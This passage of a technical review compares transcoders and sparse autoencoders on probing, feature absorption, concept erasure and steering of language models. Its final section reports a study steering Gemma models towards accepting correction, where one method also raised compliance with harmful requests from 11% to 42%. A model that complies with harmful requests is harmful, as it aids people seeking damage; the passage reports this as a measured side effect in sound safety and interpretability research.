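| Pythia-160M | 67.1 | 70.0 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.0 | 72.2 | 4 of 7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.8 | 73.9 | 0 of 3 |

The skip transcoder's late-layer lead over the SAE was clear only on Pythia-160M, where it was 3.3 points in layer 8 and 4.7 in layer 10. On Llama, the SAE was ahead in layers 8 and 10 and the skip transcoder in layer 14. On Gemma, the SAE was ahead throughout, by up to 4 points. "Similar" is a fair description of their results.

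The Gemma scores also show how little reconstruction says about detection. That SAE reconstructed its target far worse than the skip transcoder did, yet it was better at sparse probing. (Crosscoders show a related mismatch, with high explained variance and low probing scores on some networks.)

Paulo and colleagues find it surprising that transcoders do so well without being trained to preserve the information in their input. But reading the MLP's input instead of its output may help them here, as it may with explanation scores. An SAE on the residual stream would have access to the same information about the text and would also be trained to preserve it. The test didn't include one, so it doesn't show whether transcoders detect concepts better than residual-stream SAEs, which is what most people who want a detector would need to know.

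A high probing score doesn't show that a dictionary has a latent for the concept, either. Shabalin and Piotrowski probed eight transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and compared them with the most active neurons of the original MLPs. On every model, the neurons did at least as well as the transcoder. The transcoders were consistently better only at detecting bigrams (particular pairs of neighbouring words). Even there, the neurons had a mean area under the ROC curve of 0.988, although no single neuron responded only to one of the bigrams. The classifier could combine several neurons that each also responded to other things. Anyone who wants to use a single latent as a detector needs to test that latent by itself.

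### Absorption

A latent can also fail as a detector through absorption, in which a more specific latent represents part of its concept. Paulo and colleagues give the example of one latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". Both should be active on "lion". But if the decoder vector of the "lion" latent also includes the direction for "starts with L", that latent can represent both features by itself. The sparsity limit favors using one latent instead of two, so the general latent may become inactive on "lion". A researcher who used the general latent to find words that start with L would then miss "lion", and couldn't detect the omission from the latent's other activations.

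SAEBench measures how often latents for first letters lose tokens in this way, and lower scores are better. Averaged over the tested layers, the SAE and the skip transcoder scored 30 and 31 on Gemma, 45 and 46 on Llama, and 32 and 41 on Pythia-160M. The gap between them varied widely by layer. In Llama's first layer the SAE scored 81 and the skip transcoder 5, while in layer 14 the SAE scored 0.1 and the skip transcoder 52. The SAE had the lower score in 11 of 18 layers, close to the 9 expected by chance.

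Paulo and colleagues didn't expect transcoders to avoid absorption better than sparse autoencoders, because transcoders change the training target but keep the sparsity limit, which rewards absorbing general latents into more specific ones. They suggest Matryoshka training as a possible remedy for both kinds of dictionary. McDougall and colleagues used it for Gemma Scope 2.

### Why two tests of removal don't fit transcoders

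SAEBench also tests unlearning and concept erasure, in which researchers switch off latents to remove knowledge or a concept from the network. Paulo and colleagues could not adapt these tests because the latents would have to contain all the information at a given position in the residual stream.

Suppose earlier layers have written a vector of length 4 in the direction for "French", and the current MLP adds another 1. A residual-stream SAE reconstructs the full 5, so switching off its latent for French can remove all of it. Switching off a transcoder latent removes at most the 1 that the MLP added, and later layers still receive the 4. The transcoder would therefore score poorly on the test even if its latent described the MLP's contribution perfectly.

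Adding the identity to a skip transcoder's linear map turns it into a residual-stream transcoder, but this doesn't help to erase a concept, because the 4 then passes through the linear map, where switching off a latent doesn't affect it. An SAE on the MLP's output has the same limitation as a transcoder, so for erasing a concept, where the dictionary is applied matters more than its type.

### Do explanation scores predict steering?

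*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tests this on 90 SAEs and no transcoders. The researchers trained SAEs of five designs at six levels of sparsity, each with about 16,000 latents, on a middle layer of the residual stream in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. To steer with latent $i$, they added its decoder vector to the activations:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_i\, d_i$$

Here $m_i$ sets the scale, for example the latent's highest activation, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A language model then rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

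$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. Steering hard enough to force the concept into every sentence therefore scores zero if the text becomes gibberish.

Across all 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between explanation score and steering score was 0.298 (Kendall's tau). If ties are ignored, the SAE with the better explanations also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

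The link was stronger among sparse SAEs. The correlation was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, 0.35 at 80, 0.18 at 160 and slightly negative at 520. Each of these figures comes from only 15 SAEs, and only the one at 50 is statistically significant. Still, most comparisons of SAEs with transcoders use an L0 below 100, so the overall correlation may understate the link for the SAEs in those comparisons.

Choosing the right latents made a larger difference. The researchers amplified each latent and measured how much this changed the network's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Steering with the latents that changed this confidence most raised the average score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B. The gains were similar on Qwen and smaller on Gemma 2 9B.

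They then report that the correlation with explanation scores vanishes after this selection, at −0.07. But they correlated explanation scores with the percentage gain from selection, not with the resulting steering score. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain. The result shows that explanation scores don't predict how much selection helps, but not that they are irrelevant for the best latents.

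One would expect explanation scores to be only weakly linked to steering performance, since they don't test the decoder. The link may be weaker still for transcoders, whose encoder and decoder vectors refer to different places in the network. The higher explanation scores of transcoder latents are therefore no reason to expect them to steer better.

### Steering with different dictionaries

The Gemma Scope 2 report compares dictionary types in circuit analysis, but it doesn't compare SAEs and transcoders on steering or detection. On one prompt, cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than ordinary transcoders to account for a given share of the influence on the output, and skip connections reduced the number for both. McDougall and colleagues list how steering with SAE latents compares with using ordinary steering vectors as an open problem.

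Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, compare several types of dictionary directly. They trained these on eight language models with up to about 2 billion parameters, along with their own method, S2S, which trains the latents of one layer to predict those of the next. For each latent, they subtracted its average activation on negative examples from its average on positive ones. They then added these differences to the latents at every layer while the model generated text. For example, a latent that averages 2 on positive reviews and 0.5 on negative ones would be increased in proportion to the difference, 1.5.

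Stronger steering always changes more, so they adjusted the strength until every method shifted the next-token predictions by the same KL divergence, 0.05 per token. These are the results for GPT-2 Large:

| Dictionary | Shift in sentiment | Gain in truthfulness | KL divergence without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.146 | 0.293 | 0.088 |
| Transcoder | 0.155 | 0.332 | 0.075 |
| TopK SAE | 0.162 | 0.352 | 0.081 |
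| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.170 | 0.391 | 0.067 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.174 | 0.432 | 0.049 |
| Crosscoder | 0.178 | 0.412 | 0.060 |
| S2S | 0.197 | 0.498 | 0.046 |

The transcoder steered better than the basic SAE on all eight models but worse than the TopK SAE on all three GPT-2 models and Pythia-160M, so whether a transcoder steers better than an SAE depends on the SAE's sparsity method. Among the existing types, end-to-end SAEs did best in most cases.

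The dictionaries that better preserved the network's predictions also tended to steer better. The set-up may partly explain this. Kaneko and colleagues ran the network on the dictionaries' reconstructions at every layer, so errors built up before any steering, and a network degraded by those errors may respond less to steering. Researchers more often add a decoder vector to the real activations, which avoids reconstruction errors.

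The transcoder-style methods in this comparison are also unusual, because their output replaces the whole residual stream after a layer, whereas an ordinary transcoder replaces only the MLP's output. Kaneko and colleagues built all the rival dictionaries themselves, and gains in truthfulness of 0.29 to 0.50 are surprisingly large for such a small shift in the predictions. The ranking needs independent replication before anyone uses it to choose a dictionary.

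Transcoders may have a different advantage, because researchers can train the part of the network they steer. In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced one MLP with a transcoder and trained it to respond well to steering. The training rewarded a stronger preference for accepting correction and penalised any change in how the steered network answered harmful requests. They then froze the transcoder and fitted ordinary steering methods to 256 of its latents.

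One method of steering the original Gemma 3 4B towards accepting correction also raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 11% to 42% on datasets left out of the training. With the transcoder in place and the same method, the model complied with 14%, and its preference for accepting correction was about as strong. The improvement was similar on Gemma 3 12B and smaller on Llama 3.1 8B.

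Yu and colleagues compared their transcoder with the original network, so the special training could explain the whole improvement. To find out whether the type of dictionary matters, they would have to give an SAE the same training and steer the network with each.
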